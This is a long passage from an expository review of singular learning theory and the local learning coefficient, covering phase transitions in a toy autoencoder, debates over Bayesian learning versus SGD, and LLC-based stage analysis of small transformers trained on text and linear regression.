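which gives n = 601. At that size the hexagon's better fit is worth 12.35, and the LLC term takes back 9.60 and the prior 2.75. Without the prior term the crossing would come at about 445, so this lower-order correction supplies about a quarter of the predicted sample size. It is also the least certain part of the calculation. The bounded terms include other contributions, such as the sizes of the curvatures, that nobody computed, and an error of 1 in their difference would move the crossing by about 55 data points.

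Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain method far more thorough than SGLD. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, ran six chains on each, and sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The majority of samples were pentagons at first, and this changed to hexagons between 600 and 700 data points. Two smaller versions of the network also behaved as predicted. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon. With four features, which a square reconstructs perfectly, it stayed at the square for every sample size.

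The method works only for a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 data points, many samples lie far from any known critical point and are easy to misclassify. At 4,000, the posterior is so concentrated that most chains stay near the solution where they started. In a companion post, *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Liam Carroll and Edmund Lau described the result as the first empirical verification of the theory's phase transitions outside some synthetic examples, but warned against taking the figure of 601 too literally.

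The paper's formula for the probability model has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the losses in the table do not. With the factor, the same equation would put the crossing near 1,320, about twice the observed size. The match therefore holds only if the sampler used the loss without the factor.

### Gradient descent on the same network

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 data points, in batches of 20. They started the runs close to variants of the square, because runs that began there were more likely to pass through several high-loss solutions. They use the term "dynamical transition" for a move from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another, which usually appears as a sudden drop between two plateaus in the loss. At most eight of their 30 runs contained such a transition.

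In Chen and colleagues' main example, the network began near a square with one dead corner and constant guesses for both unused features, with a loss of about 0.153. The dead corner then became active, and the loss fell to 0.104. Finally, a fifth arrow grew and the network settled at the pentagon, with a loss of 0.069. They estimated the LLC every 30 epochs, and the estimate rose each time the loss dropped. Carroll and Lau call the two curves "opposing staircases". In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, and these also levelled off at the losses of known critical points.

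The LLC estimates were negative at the most degenerate squares, those with several dead corners, although a true LLC cannot be negative. Matching the step size to each solution's degeneracy removed the problem. But the next solution is not known during training, so Chen and colleagues kept one step size throughout and relied on the order of the estimates, which they report was still correct. Because the critical points of this network are known, they could tell that the sampler caused the negative values.

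No SGD run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. By the free energy formula, the hexagon outweighs the pentagon by more than a thousand to one at 1,000 data points, and it also dominated the posterior samples at that size. SGD runs on the same number of points got from a square to the pentagon at most, with or without a constant guess, and some ended at a variant of the square. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. They point out more generally that one region can overtake another in the posterior even if the two are far apart or separated by a high barrier in the loss. This is possible because the posterior assigns probability to all regions at once and, unlike SGD, doesn't have to move from one to the other.

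The two experiments therefore overlap less than their shared set of polygons suggests. Sampling confirmed the one jump that SGD did not make. SGD's clearest jump, from a square with one constant guess to the pentagon, should occur in the posterior near n = 380, just below the range where the samples are reliable. The five-feature network comes closest to allowing a direct comparison, since its sampled posterior did go from a square to a pentagon.

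### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues conjectured that whenever training moves a network from one critical point to another, there is some sample size at which the posterior jumps between the same two points. They called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. A jump in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training, so the missing step from pentagon to hexagon does not count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also does not predict the training step at which a transition will happen.

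It does restrict which transitions are possible. Training lowers the loss, and if we ignore the bounded terms, the posterior jumps to a region of lower loss only if that region has a higher LLC. Carroll and Lau infer that the LLC should rise at every drop in the loss, and that when a run has several transitions, each later one should raise the LLC more for the same reduction in loss. The second prediction follows because the critical sample size increases with the ratio of the rise in LLC to the drop in loss, but it assumes that training makes the transitions in the same order as the posterior would. Neither prediction failed in the toy model. When Chen and colleagues added the prior terms, most of the transitions still appeared to have an antecedent, but the analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between squares with dead corners because the predicted sample sizes were so small.

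This test was easy to pass, because solutions in the catalogue with lower loss mostly have higher LLC estimates. Almost any path down through them would show the loss stepping down as the LLC estimate steps up. Carroll and Lau reply that training often skips solutions of intermediate loss, so something besides a general descent must determine the path. That inference is reasonable, but the cause need not be free energy. Chen and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on deep linear networks, in which gradient descent moves from saddle to saddle and learns the strongest patterns in the data first. The loss also falls there as the solutions grow more complex, and the equations of gradient descent explain this without any posterior.

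A better test would use a network in which loss and LLC are less closely correlated. A transition in which both clearly fell would be evidence against the hypothesis, unless the bounded terms could account for it. Later studies found the LLC estimate rising in other systems, including a reinforcement learning agent, but each rise has the same two possible explanations as in the toy model.

### The dispute over Bayesian learning and gradient descent

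In the theory, the posterior changes because the sample size n grows, whereas in an ordinary training run the dataset is fixed and the number of steps grows. Carroll and Lau acknowledge that it "remains unclear" what such a theory implies about training. Replacing n with training time in the argument about internal model selection gives a plausible account of training, in which simple solutions come first and accurate ones later, but no theorem justifies the replacement.

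The best-known public argument about the theory's relevance began in November 2023, a month after the toy model paper appeared. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked on generalisation in neural networks, started it with *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse mentions the objection that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, but does not share it, arguing that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Skalse objects instead that a low learning coefficient does not guarantee a simple function, so the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise well from limited data. Skalse also objects that the theory's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains generalisation.

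Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the toy model paper, replied in the comments. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise, and thought that some expository posts had left readers with the wrong impression. Murfet also suspected that the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD was larger than Skalse believed, and considered it an empirical question how far the large-n formulas hold at realistic dataset sizes. The toy model was the main evidence that they can hold at a few hundred data points, and Murfet left open whether the same is true of language models. Murfet and Skalse both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding phase transitions than for explaining generalisation.

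Another commenter argued that the difference between SGD and sampling matters much more than people realise. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the examples even though a solution that generalises is available, and the commenter thought SGD could not do this if it behaved like a sampler. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so a sampler would occasionally find it too, and asked whether SGD finds it more often than a sampler would. The toy model allows a similar comparison. At 1,000 data points nearly all of the posterior should be at the hexagon, but SGD runs that start near a square do not reach it. That is a large discrepancy, though the starting points were chosen to produce transitions, not to represent ordinary training.

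*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* has since made the objection about infinite data more specific. It considers a network with 128 hidden units and 256 parameters that must return zero for every input. The exact learning coefficient is 64, because setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero solves the task and leaves the incoming weights free. But the network's functions consist mostly of a few smooth components, and the finer components are too small to detect until the sample size n is enormous. At any practical sample size, the LLC estimate is therefore well below 64 and grows roughly with the square of log n. By the post's calculation, it would reach 64 only at a sample size larger than is physically possible.

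The post makes an exception for models with about 20 parameters, where the exact coefficient can be the right description, and the toy autoencoder has 18. The formula's success on the autoencoder therefore gives little reason to expect it to predict critical sample sizes in larger networks. The post still treats the estimate as a useful measure of degeneracy at a given scale, even if that degeneracy has nothing to do with an exact singularity.

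### SGD as diffusion

Two later works try to derive a connection between gradient descent and the learning coefficient instead of assuming one. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) starts from how far the weights travel during training. A particle in ordinary diffusion travels a distance proportional to the square root of time. Late in training, the weights of the networks in the paper spread more slowly than that, like a fluid seeping through porous rock. In the paper's model, the LLC describes the shape of the pores, and a second number, the spectral dimension, describes how much of the available space SGD reaches in a given time.

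If this process settles into a steady state within some region, they show that the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to

exp(−L(w)/D),

where the friction is set to 1, L is the training loss and D measures how easily the weights move through the region. This has the same form as a tempered posterior with a flat prior, except that the temperature depends on the mobility of SGD as well as on the amount of data. Compared with the Bayesian posterior, SGD puts more weight on regions it can easily reach.

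The derivation assumes large batches, weights close to a critical point, and a D that is nearly constant across the region. Since D depends on the LLC, the LLC must be nearly constant too, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker note tends to be true away from phase transitions. The 2026 conference version restricts the claim further, to plain SGD and to a steady state "if it exists". The result lends some support to treating a checkpoint on a plateau as a sample from a local tempered posterior, as the LLC estimator does. It does not describe how a network moves from one plateau to the next, which is the subject of the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

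Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with added random noise on a fixed dataset, in the limit of a very small learning rate. The process starts at zero loss, and Larsson examines where the noise takes it. In the earlier example, w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, which form two crossing valleys. Away from the crossing, the LLC is 1/2 in the valley along the w₂-axis and 1/4 in the valley along the w₁-axis.

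Suppose the weights are in the first valley. Noise keeps pushing them sideways, up the walls, and the gradient pushes them back. The walls are lower near the crossing, so the gradient on a wall also pushes the weights slightly along the valley, towards the crossing. Averaged over the noise, this gives a steady pull of strength 2/|w₂|, which grows without limit as the weights approach the crossing. They reach it, pass into the second valley and do not return. There the pull back towards the crossing is only 1/(2|w₁|), too weak to hold them, so they wander along the second valley indefinitely. With u²v², where both valleys have the same LLC, the weights stop at the crossing, which has the higher multiplicity.

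Larsson's theorem extends this picture to any analytic loss. It groups the zero-loss parameters by LLC and multiplicity, and gives a candidate for the limiting motion within each class. That motion can leave a class only for a more degenerate one. The theorem does not use the growing dataset of the Bayesian theory, so it addresses the objection more directly than the toy model did. It is also consistent with a remark by Skalse, who had described a non-analytic loss on which a random walk does not stay near the most singular point, and expected an analytic version to be flatter there and trap the walk.

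Larsson's analysis is still far from describing real training. It assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, whereas the noise in SGD depends on the data and the weights. The loss must be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks, including the toy autoencoder. Larsson does not prove that the noisy process converges to the candidate motion, and leaves open how behaviour at small learning rates on a fixed dataset relates to Watanabe's large-sample theory.

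Larsson's weights also drift towards a lower LLC while the loss stays at zero, whereas in the toy model the LLC estimate rises as the loss falls. The two are compatible, since a network could acquire structure as the loss falls and then drift towards a more degenerate version of the same solution. But the Langevin result concerns only the drift, so it cannot explain why the LLC estimate steps up as the loss steps down.

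### A rerun with 20 seeds

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum trained a similar toy autoencoder, also with a two-dimensional bottleneck, to test how reliably the LLC estimate detects a transition. Each input feature was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, which was 0.7 in the standard setting. The inputs were less sparse than in the work of Chen and colleagues, where only one feature is active in each input. The transition to detect was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions it uses, from about 1.81 to 2.00.

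In the rerun, 20 runs differed only in their random seed. About a quarter had a plateau followed by a clean jump, and about a fifth never escaped a poor solution. Chen and colleagues had seen transitions in a similar share of their runs, at most eight of 30, but the plots in their main text and appendix show the runs that had them. When a clean jump occurred in the rerun, the LLC estimate at that point was consistently higher than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The estimate responded to this late jump and not to the first appearance of the features much earlier, around step 700.

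Changing the sparsity produced a more damaging result. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps two of the features, one for each dimension, and no transition takes place. If movement in the LLC estimate reflected the formation of structure, the estimate should have drifted less over training than it did at 0.7, but it drifted about three times as much. According to the forum post, this falsifies the claim that LLC drift tracks circuit formation.

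That is a fair conclusion about drift, the overall movement of the estimate during training. It does not refute Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns transitions between critical points, and a jump in effective rank differs from a change from one polygon to another. Comparing two sparsities also means comparing two loss functions, whose curvatures and gradients may distort the estimate differently. But the same difficulty arises in interpreting an LLC curve from a larger network, usually without a list of critical points to check it against. The post recommends using the estimate only to confirm a transition already found with another measure, such as effective rank.

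## Stages in a two-layer language model

Nobody has a catalogue of critical points for a language model, so researchers have to divide its training into stages using the LLC curve, then check the result against separate measures of what the network has learned. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for two kinds of small transformer, one of which predicts text. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2025 under a different title.

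Hoogland and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model predicts later parts of a text better because of what came earlier in it, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues had linked this ability to induction heads, whose circuit needs at least two layers. The language model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and omits the other processing layers that transformers usually contain. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 5,000. More than three quarters of its 3.36 million parameters are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps, or about five billion tokens, on a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept the learning rate constant, so changes in it cannot explain any of the stages.

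### From a curve to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues saved the weights every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of their analysis. Each LLC estimate came from 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps. Computing the full curve took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for training the model. They reset the random seed at each checkpoint so every estimate used the same batches and injected noise. This makes the curve smoother and neighbouring points easier to compare.

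They then fitted a Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through noisy points, and computed the slope of the LLC estimate against the logarithm of the training step. They chose the logarithm because the estimate changes more slowly as training goes on. A stage ends where this slope is zero, which is easy to locate at a peak or a trough because the slope changes sign there. If the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never reach zero, so they placed the boundary where it came closest to zero, within a set tolerance.

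Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the boundaries: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against the step or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgment. The choices affect some boundaries more than others. The slope against the logarithm is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same peaks and troughs. But with the logarithm, a fixed tolerance is much stricter late in training, because a rise of one unit per thousand steps counts as a slope of 0.9 at step 900 and 17 at step 17,000.

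The table gives the five stages under the labels that Hoogland and colleagues use, with the measures they compared.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram score |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Loss without positional embedding; n-gram score |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token score |
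| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Prefix-matching score; in-context learning score |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The LLC estimate rises on both sides of steps 900 and 17,000, so those two boundaries may depend on the tolerance. Steps 6,500 and 8,500 don't need a tolerance because they are a peak and a trough, but the dip between them is only 1.57 deep in a curve that rises by about 58 overall. Enough smoothing would remove the dip, and LM3 with it. The end points are also approximate. For the same network, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) puts the end of LM4 at step 17,500 and uses a checkpoint at step 9,000 for the end of LM3. Both are 500 steps later than the boundaries above, a difference equal to a quarter of LM3's length.

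The 2024 version of the paper also used a second method to find the boundaries between stages. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of texts throughout training, reduced them to a few principal components, and looked for sharp turns in the path they traced. They found turns at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, near two of the four boundaries. Such paths can be misleading, because a random walk also produces regular curves when reduced to its principal components. The journal version uses only the LLC to divide training into stages.

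The sampler's settings were closer to those of the later Pythia experiments than to those of the calibration on deep linear networks. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7, which they derived from the batch size instead of the dataset size, and γ to 100, so τr² is about 0.2. By the quadratic formula, a direction then needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute 1/4, half of its maximum. The curve may therefore reflect the steepness of the loss as much as its degeneracy. A comparison with Hessian statistics could help separate the two, but Hoogland and colleagues made one only for their linear regression model.

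### Bigrams and the boundary at step 900

The stages cover the whole run, so any change in the network must fall within one of them. Matching a change to a stage is therefore informative only if the change begins or ends near a boundary. The boundary at step 900 has the best support by that standard.

During LM1, the network learns bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens such as the two halves of "ab/out". Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data. Their bigram score is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions, so it is lowest when the model makes the best possible use of the current token and ignores everything before it. The score reached its minimum at the end of LM1, about 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

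At the same point, the model began to use the order of the tokens, which it gets from its positional embedding, a learned vector for each position in the text. Hoogland and colleagues set these vectors to zero and measured the loss at 13 positions, from the first token to the thousandth. Until step 900, removing the vectors made almost no difference to the loss at any of these positions. Afterwards, removing them clearly raised the loss.

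Predictions of common longer sequences, such as "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on", began to improve suddenly at the same boundary. To measure this, Hoogland and colleagues collected 1,000 common sequences of n tokens, or n-grams, and computed the average loss on their last tokens. The n-gram score is the loss on the nth token of ordinary text divided by this average, which corrects for the general benefit of more context. For n = 3 and n = 4, the score rose substantially during LM2.

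These three results are closely related, so they are not three separate confirmations. A model that uses only the current token doesn't need position. Once it uses position, it can learn longer sequences, and its predictions move away from the bigram frequencies. The plateau in the LLC estimate closely coincided with this change. How general this match is depends partly on the tokenizer. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary may have made the plateau more prominent, because each bigram is much rarer with a larger vocabulary.

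The end of LM2 is less distinct. The n-gram score improves during the stage, but Hoogland and colleagues name no skill that the model finishes learning at step 6,500, as it does bigrams at step 900. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation between positions in the positional embedding, compared with about 61% for a random walk. They infer that the embedding vectors lie roughly along a line, which would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens. Their last snapshot was at step 6,400, so it is unclear from these snapshots whether this process stopped at the boundary.

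### An induction circuit spread over three stages

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the induction circuit with three scores. They computed two of these, the attention scores, on sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on familiar phrases.

- **Previous-token score.** This measures how strongly a head attends from the last token of a sequence to the one just before it. It rose during both LM3 and LM4 for the two first-layer heads that end up in the circuit.
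- **Prefix-matching score.** This measures how strongly a head attends, at a repeated token, to the place where that token occurred earlier. It rose during LM4 for two second-layer heads, which are the induction heads.
- **In-context learning score.** This is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over about 100,000 texts. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the additional context. The score fell during LM4.

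The change is visible in individual words such as "Dursley", which is three tokens in this vocabulary. During LM3 and LM4, the model became better at completing the name once it had already appeared in a text.

LM4 therefore corresponds well to the formation of induction heads and the in-context learning that follows from them. LM3 corresponds less well to the formation of previous-token heads, because the previous-token score kept rising after LM3 ended and some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token during LM2.

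The weights show that the circuit began to form earlier still. Hoogland and colleagues measured the connection between heads with a composition score, calculated from the weights alone, which compares the directions one head writes to with those a later head reads from. Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads. In LM3 and LM4, they continued to compose with the previous-token heads, while their scores with other first-layer heads fell. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

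Wang and colleagues estimate that this gradual rise begins at about step 2,000 and changes slope near step 8,500. The change of slope fits the boundary between LM3 and LM4 well, but step 2,000 is in the middle of LM2, where the LLC curve has no plateau. The circuit starts to affect predictions in LM4, but it begins to form several thousand steps before that stage starts.

### The fall in the LLC estimate during LM3

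Hoogland and colleagues have no settled explanation for the LLC's fall of 1.57 in LM3. They suggest that it may involve interaction between heads, and that the stage needs further mechanistic study. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) give this idea some support in a follow-up on the same network, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Around LM3 the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model, and they argue that coordination between heads in different layers is likely to emerge then, including in a second circuit besides the induction circuit. But coordination does not by itself explain why the LLC should fall.

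Internal model selection does not explain it either. Bounded terms aside, that mechanism produces a jump to a region of lower loss only when that region has the higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues point out that existing theories of how networks develop, including the one for deep linear networks, describe only rises in complexity. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, but they regard a full theory of such stages as an open problem.

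The other stages partly fit Carroll and Lau's inference from the toy autoencoder that each later transition should raise the LLC more for the same reduction in loss. The estimate rose by about 11 per nat of loss reduction in LM1, 18 in LM2 and 22 in LM4. LM3 and LM5 break the pattern, because the estimate fell in LM3 and rose by only about 5 per nat in LM5. The comparison is loose, because Carroll and Lau's argument concerns moves between critical points and nobody has shown that this network is near a critical point at any of the stage boundaries. For the same reason, the fall in LM3 does not refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues offered a working hypothesis that parts of the model are at critical points for parts of the data, and said that the theoretical justification for their method remained unclear.

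The fall might also come from the estimator. On a pure slope, by Cai's formula, these settings would lower the estimate by about 4.7 times the squared length of the gradient. If that squared length grew by a third of a unit between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the estimate would fall by the observed amount even if degeneracy did not change. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising the procedure works at all far from a minimum, but report that the estimates were stable throughout training when the tether was strong enough. A stable estimate can still contain this kind of error, so measuring the gradient across LM3 would be a useful check.

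### The last two thirds of training

LM5 runs from step 17,000 to step 50,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant structural or behavioural change in it, although the loss still fell by 0.34, almost as much as in LM4 and nearly twice as much as in LM3. In 2025 Wang and colleagues did find one change by mapping tokens according to how the attention heads respond to them. A group of spaces that follow other spaces joined a region of newlines at some point after step 17,500. They have not fully explained the mechanism behind this group.

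Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their list of developments is complete. They expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to produce plateaus. On that view, the model could have acquired many small skills during LM5 without visibly changing the LLC curve. This is plausible, but it makes the method harder to test, because researchers can treat a stage with no known mechanism as a discovery still to be explained and a mechanism with no matching stage as too small to show. Estimates late in training were also noisy, and Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from the further divisions that the fitted curve suggested within LM5.

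### Other seeds and a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues compared five runs of the two-layer model with different initial weights and data orders, using fewer sampling chains for the additional runs. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five, including the fall in the LLC during LM3. That fall is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, although a bias from the gradient would also recur if every run went through a similar change. In three runs, the procedure further divided the period after LM4. The published comparison contains only the loss and LLC curves, so it shows that the plateaus recur, but not that the bigram, attention and in-context learning scores align with them in every run.

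The one-layer model is a more informative control. It has 3.09 million parameters and the same vocabulary and training data, but with one layer it cannot form the kind of induction circuit described above. Moving from bigrams to longer sequences does not require a second layer, so if the first plateau reflects that move, the one-layer model should have the plateau too. It has one at the same checkpoint, step 900. At that step, its bigram score was lowest, it began to benefit from the positional embedding, and its n-gram scores suddenly began to improve.

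In the two-layer model, the LLC estimate rises until step 900, which is the first boundary. In the one-layer model, it falls between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 is the second boundary. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this fall closely, but noticed that it precedes a bump in the loss, as the fall in LM3 does. Both models reach the same bigram solution by step 900, so the direction of the LLC curve is a poor guide to what the network is learning, even where the boundary is in the right place.

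Part of the difference may come from the sampler settings. Hoogland and colleagues used a step size of 0.003 and γ = 300 for the one-layer model, and 0.001 and 100 for the two-layer model. The larger γ reduces τr² to about 0.07, which changes how much each direction contributes to the estimate. Running the sampler on both models with the same settings would show whether the early fall comes from the network or from the measurement.

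### Correlation and cause

The titles of successive versions made stronger claims about cause. A workshop paper on the language model alone, by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, was called *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. In the 2025 journal title, degeneracy "drives" the stages. But in the text of the journal version, Hoogland and colleagues write only that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour, and they leave a causal connection to future work.

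Hoogland and colleagues could not establish a causal link between degeneracy and circuit formation from their experiments on the language model, because they observed a single sequence of checkpoints and did not alter the degeneracy to see whether the circuit then formed earlier, later or not at all. Forming a circuit could change the LLC, a more degenerate region could make a circuit easier to reach, or both could follow from the order in which gradient descent learns patterns in the data. They also present the network as a case study and do not expect every transformer to develop in the same order.

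The order of the stages was unsurprising, because Olsson and colleagues had already found that models with no attention layers learn bigrams, that one-layer models also learn sequences with gaps, and that induction heads require two layers. Hoogland and colleagues therefore had good reason to try the measures they chose. The two-layer model goes through a similar progression in one training run. The LLC curve was still useful, because the boundaries are hard to see in the loss and the procedure finds them without any information about bigrams or attention heads.

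A more demanding test would be to predict a transition from the curve before it happens. Barez and colleagues call the agreement between LLC curves and known developments in transformers the central empirical result of developmental interpretability. But they report that researchers have so far matched the two only after training, and that nobody has yet demonstrated a prediction in advance.

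## Stages in a transformer that learns linear regression

The second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied learns linear regression, and its LLC estimate falls much further than the language model's did in LM3. The best possible predictor for this task has an exact formula, so researchers can compare the network with it, which they cannot do for text.

### The task and its best solution

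Each sequence has a hidden vector t of four numbers, called the task. The network receives example pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of four numbers and y is the dot product of t and x plus some noise. It then predicts y for a new x, eight times per sequence, first with no examples and finally with seven. Since t changes with every sequence, the network can't store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples.

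The components of t and the noise are Gaussian. In that case, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the average of t over the posterior is the ridge regression estimate. If X is the matrix whose rows are the example inputs and Y the list of their outputs, this estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction t̂·x has the lowest possible expected squared error. With no examples, t̂ is zero.

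The network has two layers and 51,717 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 new sequences, without weight decay. They estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints and divided training into stages at the plateaus, as they did for the language model. With nβ at 66.7 and γ at 13.3, τr² is about 5, compared with 0.2 for the language model. A direction with a curvature of only 0.2 therefore contributes half its maximum.

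### From a context-free guess to collapsing weights

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions that ignore the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Collapse of normalisation weights spreads |
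| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In LR1, the network learns to predict roughly zero for every input, which is the best guess if it ignores the examples. The mean square of its predictions reached its minimum of 0.1 slightly after the stage ended. LR1 resembles the language model's bigram stage.

In the first half of LR2, the network learned to use the examples in the sequence. At first its predictions improved early in the sequence and temporarily worsened later in the sequence. From about step 23,000, the gain from the later examples stopped growing, while the gain from the first few kept growing for the rest of training.

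During LR3, the network became worse at sequences whose inputs were much larger than usual, although its loss on ordinary sequences kept falling. For inputs with a scale factor above about 3, performance declined from about step 75,000 to step 130,000, starting in the middle of the stage and ending close to the stage boundary. Larger values of t caused no such decline.

The last change involves layer normalisation, which rescales the network's 64 internal activations and multiplies each by a learned weight. In LR3 and LR4, many of these weights in the final normalisation module went to zero, so the network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. In LR4, weights in earlier normalisation modules also went to zero, most clearly in the one before the first attention layer.

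All five stages appeared in each of five training runs, with little variation. The first two boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC curve is mainly useful for finding the later ones. During LR5, the LLC rises by less than 4.2, the average standard deviation between LLC estimates with different sampler seeds.

Hoogland and colleagues trained this transformer, unlike the language model, with a learning rate that rose steadily until step 250,000 and then fell. This complicates the interpretation, because Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates went with lower LLC estimates in an image classifier. Here the estimate fell in LR3 and LR4, mostly while the learning rate was rising, and rose slightly in LR5, while the rate was falling. The schedule cannot fully explain the pattern, because the estimate rose by 149 during LR2, when the learning rate was also rising.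 A run at a constant learning rate would show how much the schedule contributes.

### Why a falling LLC is a problem for the theory

Over LR3 and LR4, the LLC estimate fell by 56.4, a third of its gain over the first two stages, while the loss fell by 0.12. As with LM3, internal model selection cannot explain this. The earlier solution had both a higher loss and a higher estimated LLC, so the posterior should never have favoured it, if we ignore bounded terms.

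Under the free energy formula, the LLC can fall while the loss stays constant, which lowers the free energy by log n times the drop in the LLC. This explains why the more degenerate solution is preferable, but not why the network reached the other one first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the order may come from a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training. The drift towards more degenerate parameters in Larsson's analysis is one possible mechanism.

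The bounded terms could in principle also favour the earlier solution for a while, but this is implausible here if n is the number of training sequences. The network had trained on about 32 million sequences by the start of LR4, so a loss reduction of 0.05 lowers the free energy by about 1.6 million, which the bounded terms would have to outweigh. But this interpretation of n also fails for LR2, where the LLC rises as the theory predicts. With the changes in the table, the posterior would switch at about 400 sequences, and the network had already trained on 256,000 when LR2 began. The theory is therefore only a qualitative analogy for these stages.

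Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse of the normalisation weights explains part of the fall in the LLC. When a dimension's normalisation weight and bias are both zero, the next layer receives nothing from that dimension, so the weights that read from it can take any value without changing the output. Each dimension of the normalisation module before the first attention layer feeds 192 attention weights. If the loss had curved quadratically along all 192, losing one dimension would lower the LLC by 96. That is more than the whole observed fall, so either the loss was already nearly flat along many of these directions, or the collapse was too incomplete to free them. In the final normalisation module, a collapsed dimension directly frees only one trained weight in the output matrix. This difference would be consistent with the larger fall in LR4, when the collapse reached the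 first attention layer.

The argument requires weights of exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how small a weight must be to count as zero in practice. They also do not know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the LLC estimate. The timing does not match perfectly either, because the final module's weights began to shrink towards the end of LR2, while the estimate was still rising.

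The LLC estimate falls similarly in another small transformer, where the mechanism is clearer. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. The estimate rose as the model learned to sort, then levelled off while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. When the heads divided the numbers between them, both the estimate and the loss fell. The division and the fall in the estimate also occurred without weight decay. However, the estimate fell slightly even in a model with only one head, so the division cannot be the only cause.

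### The comparison with Hessian statistics

Describing the loss near a checkpoint with the Hessian takes less computation than estimating the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and its largest eigenvalues throughout training. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. They rose with the LLC estimate early in LR2 but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising. At about step 120,000 they began to rise again, while the LLC estimate continued to fall.

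When τr² is very small, the LLC estimate is approximately proportional to the trace, so the two curves would have the same shape. In this network they move in opposite directions for long stretches, so the estimate is not just a rescaled trace. This conclusion does not carry over to the language model, because its estimates used a much smaller τr².

A few very steep directions can dominate the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, whereas each direction can add at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate on a quadratic loss. The estimate could therefore differ from both statistics even if the loss were exactly quadratic, so such a difference does not show that the estimate detects forms of degeneracy that the Hessian cannot. A better comparison would put all the Hessian's eigenvalues into the quadratic formula and check whether the result reproduces the LLC curve.

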